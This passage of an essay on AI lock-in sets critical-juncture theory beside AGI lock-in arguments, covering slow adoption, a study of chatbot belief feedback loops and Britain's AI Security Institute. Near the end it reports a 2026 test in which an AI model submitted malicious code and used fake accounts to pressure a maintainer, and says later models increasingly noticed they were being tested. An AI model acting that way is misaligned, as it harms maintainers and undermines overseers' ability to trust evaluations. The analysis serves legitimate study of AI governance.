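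### Organisations that change slowly

How long workers keep that power depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit adoption more than AI's capabilities do. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they criticise people, including many heads of AI companies, who assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They also criticise those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

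Medicine is their main example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Kapoor and colleagues think the next step is to ask whether researchers could test drugs faster, for instance by doing more of the work in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. They regard institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that AI's effects will be small.

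They also see a widening gap between how well AI does tasks with checkable answers and how well it does open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Their main argument would hold even if this gap closed, because hospitals and ministries could still take years to reorganise around an AI system that could do everything.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the open period may be long by Capoccia and Kelemen's standards. A century-long effect has a temporal leverage of 50 if the juncture lasted two years, but only 4 if it lasted 25. A slow transition would also give people more chances to notice and reverse mistakes.

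But slow adoption does not make the result less durable. A government that took fifty years to replace its soldiers and officials with loyal AI might end up as secure as one that took five. Bottlenecks also differ between uses, so rules that slow AI in medicine would do little to stop a ruler from automating the police.

### Do chatbots narrow what people believe?

AI could also make beliefs persist through increasing returns. Companies train language models on what people write, people pick up some beliefs from the models' output, and companies then train new models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations to study whether this loop could entrench false beliefs.

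In the mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone receives a new, imperfect measurement each round. People also consult the AI, which forms its view partly from theirs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as their own. Because people treat the AI as an independent source, they count their own earlier beliefs again when it repeats them. The group settles on the truth if

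(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and is certain not to if the product is above 1.

An echo grows or shrinks on each trip from people to the AI and back by a factor equal to the number of people times the two weights. With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the factor is 0.64, and about 1% of an echo remains after ten trips. With both weights at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and the echo grows 38-fold over ten trips. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so when the echo grows exponentially, no amount of later evidence removes early errors.

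How easily the threshold is crossed depends on how the AI combines beliefs. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough. But if the AI averaged people's beliefs, so that each person's weight was 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves for lock-in to occur. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and knowledge that AI gains independently of humans could also work against lock-in.

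In the simulation, a small language model played 100 people and an expert they consulted. The simulated people began with opinions from an online debating forum on four topics, such as whether a falling population would be good for the young. In each round, the expert summarised everybody's views and the simulated people revised their own. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, two opposing camps had become a single cluster after 200 rounds. Real people might not converge as strongly, because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no fresh evidence about the topics.

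The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. They tested whether variety fell over time and whether its trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users would change gradually, so a sudden turn on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it.

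The variety of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three switches that the researchers could examine, although the result for one depended on how they measured variety. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

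Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and cannot say why the turns occurred. People's messages are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, since someone may ask a chatbot fewer moral questions because they have found other uses for it. The researchers suggest randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) raises a similar concern about how people write and reason, but it is an opinion article and reports no such trial.

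Even if trials confirmed the loop, it would fit the economic sense of lock-in. It would continue only while companies kept training models on people's messages and people kept trusting the answers. A company could stop doing so, and users could lose trust after a scandal, so the loop alone would not keep a belief in place for thousands of years.

### The two theories side by side

The older theory and the arguments about AGI agree most about how a lasting arrangement begins and least about what would keep it going.

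| | Critical-juncture theory | AGI lock-in arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **The opening** | A crisis or shock loosens constraints for a short time | AGI offers new means of control, suddenly or gradually |
| **The role of choice** | Often large during the juncture, smaller afterwards | Very large for the founders, possibly almost none afterwards |
| **Mechanism of reproduction** | People's investments, interests, beliefs and habits | Preserved goals, loyal AI staff and a lack of serious rivals |
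| **Sources of later change** | New generations, reinterpretation, rivals and new shocks | Errors that AI systems share, natural disasters, aliens, or the goal itself |
| **Expected end** | Usually within decades or centuries | Possibly not for millions of years |
| **Evidence** | Comparisons of past cases and records of lifespans | Technical arguments, analogies and early experiments |

Both theories describe an opening, a period when people can do things that were previously too difficult. In the older theory, the opening usually ends when constraints return, as when an army restores order. In the AGI arguments, it may end because one group has used the technology to stop everyone else from acting, so a researcher who waited for the old constraints to return might miss the end. Gradual disempowerment may have no distinct opening.

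*The role of choice.* Founders' choices matter more in the AGI arguments than in accounts of earlier critical junctures, because later generations might be unable to revise them. But past founders often failed to foresee the effects of their choices, as with Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome and Germany's training law of 1897. An AI system that preserved its founders' instructions could also preserve their mistakes.

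*The mechanism of reproduction.* Every institution in the older studies survived because people had reasons to keep it going, such as the income that Brazil's union leaders drew from the union tax. AI systems that staffed an institution might need no such reward. AI could also create the older kind of dependence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes this by applying Pierson's work to AI infrastructure. Once companies and governments have invested heavily in a system and organised their work around it, they may find it hard to leave. Their supplier could then stay entrenched for decades, even if nobody's values were preserved for a million years.

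Institutions usually change because people reinterpret them, compete with them or grow up with different views. *AGI and Lock-in* describes ways to suppress all three. The remaining dangers to an institution's stability, such as Wei Dai's example of an argument that misleads every AI system at once, are harder to study because most have no precedent.

No record of past institutions shows the yearly risk of ending falling to almost nothing, as the AGI arguments require. The two sides would still disagree about whether it could fall that far even if they agreed that AI was a critical juncture.

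Historians can study completed cases of earlier critical junctures, though they often choose them with the outcome in mind. There are no completed cases of lock-in from AGI, but researchers can study parts of the argument separately, such as whether AI systems keep their goals after further training and whether governments replace their officials with AI. Evidence against any essential part would weaken the argument, so researchers can test it without waiting a thousand years to see whether lock-in lasts.

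### A test case: Britain's AI Security Institute

The rules for identifying a juncture are easier to judge when applied to a real institution, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. This government body tests advanced AI systems and has a three-year history. The outcome to explain is whether the British government tests such systems itself.

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a British government white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators instead of creating a new one. That spring, well-known researchers warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Ministers set up a taskforce on advanced AI, and in November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. The institute was not a regulator and could not stop a company from releasing a model. Its creation was an example of layering, since the existing regulators kept their roles.

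These months arguably count as a critical juncture for government testing under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition. The white paper is good evidence that ministers had a real alternative, because they could have kept to its plan and created nothing new. The case is weaker for AI regulation as a whole, because the institute gained no power to make rules.

Comparing countries weakens the claim further. The United States announced a similar institute in the same week, so a British decision cannot be the whole explanation. Nagar and Eaves trace Britain's institute to its policymakers' fear of harm, but the arrival of capable chatbots was a shock to both countries. Jedlička contrasts the binding rules of the European Union and China with the more voluntary American approach. Part of that difference predates the shock, since the European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021.

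Labour kept the institute after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security, which is a mild case of conversion. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

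The institute has survived for three years, which is weak evidence that it will last. A body with a 20% yearly chance of closing has a 51% chance of surviving three years, while one with a 2% yearly chance of closing has a 94% chance. Someone who thought in 2023 that the institute was equally likely to be either kind should now put the chance that it is the durable kind at about 65%. Collier and Munck would therefore still treat the legacy as a hypothesis.

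The institute has developed skills and relationships that may make it harder to close, though nobody has yet tried to close it. Its staff have learned to test models, AI companies have become used to working with them, and it shares information with its American counterpart. But ministers founded it without an act of Parliament, so it is easier to abolish than a body with its own law.

The institute's record provides almost no evidence about the radical claim, because people staff the institute, ministers fund it, and voters can replace the ministers. Evidence for lock-in would have to be quite different, such as AI systems that kept running the tests and enforcing the results after a new government had told them to stop.

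*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a more immediate test, under which AI remains governable if audits, deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave, and incident reports reliably reduce harm. The July test shows that the institute can discover dangerous behaviour, but it is harder to show that its work makes AI safer in ordinary use, because models increasingly suspect they are being tested. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. If that trend continues, the institute could keep its staff, budget and access to new models while learning less each year about how those models behave outside tests.
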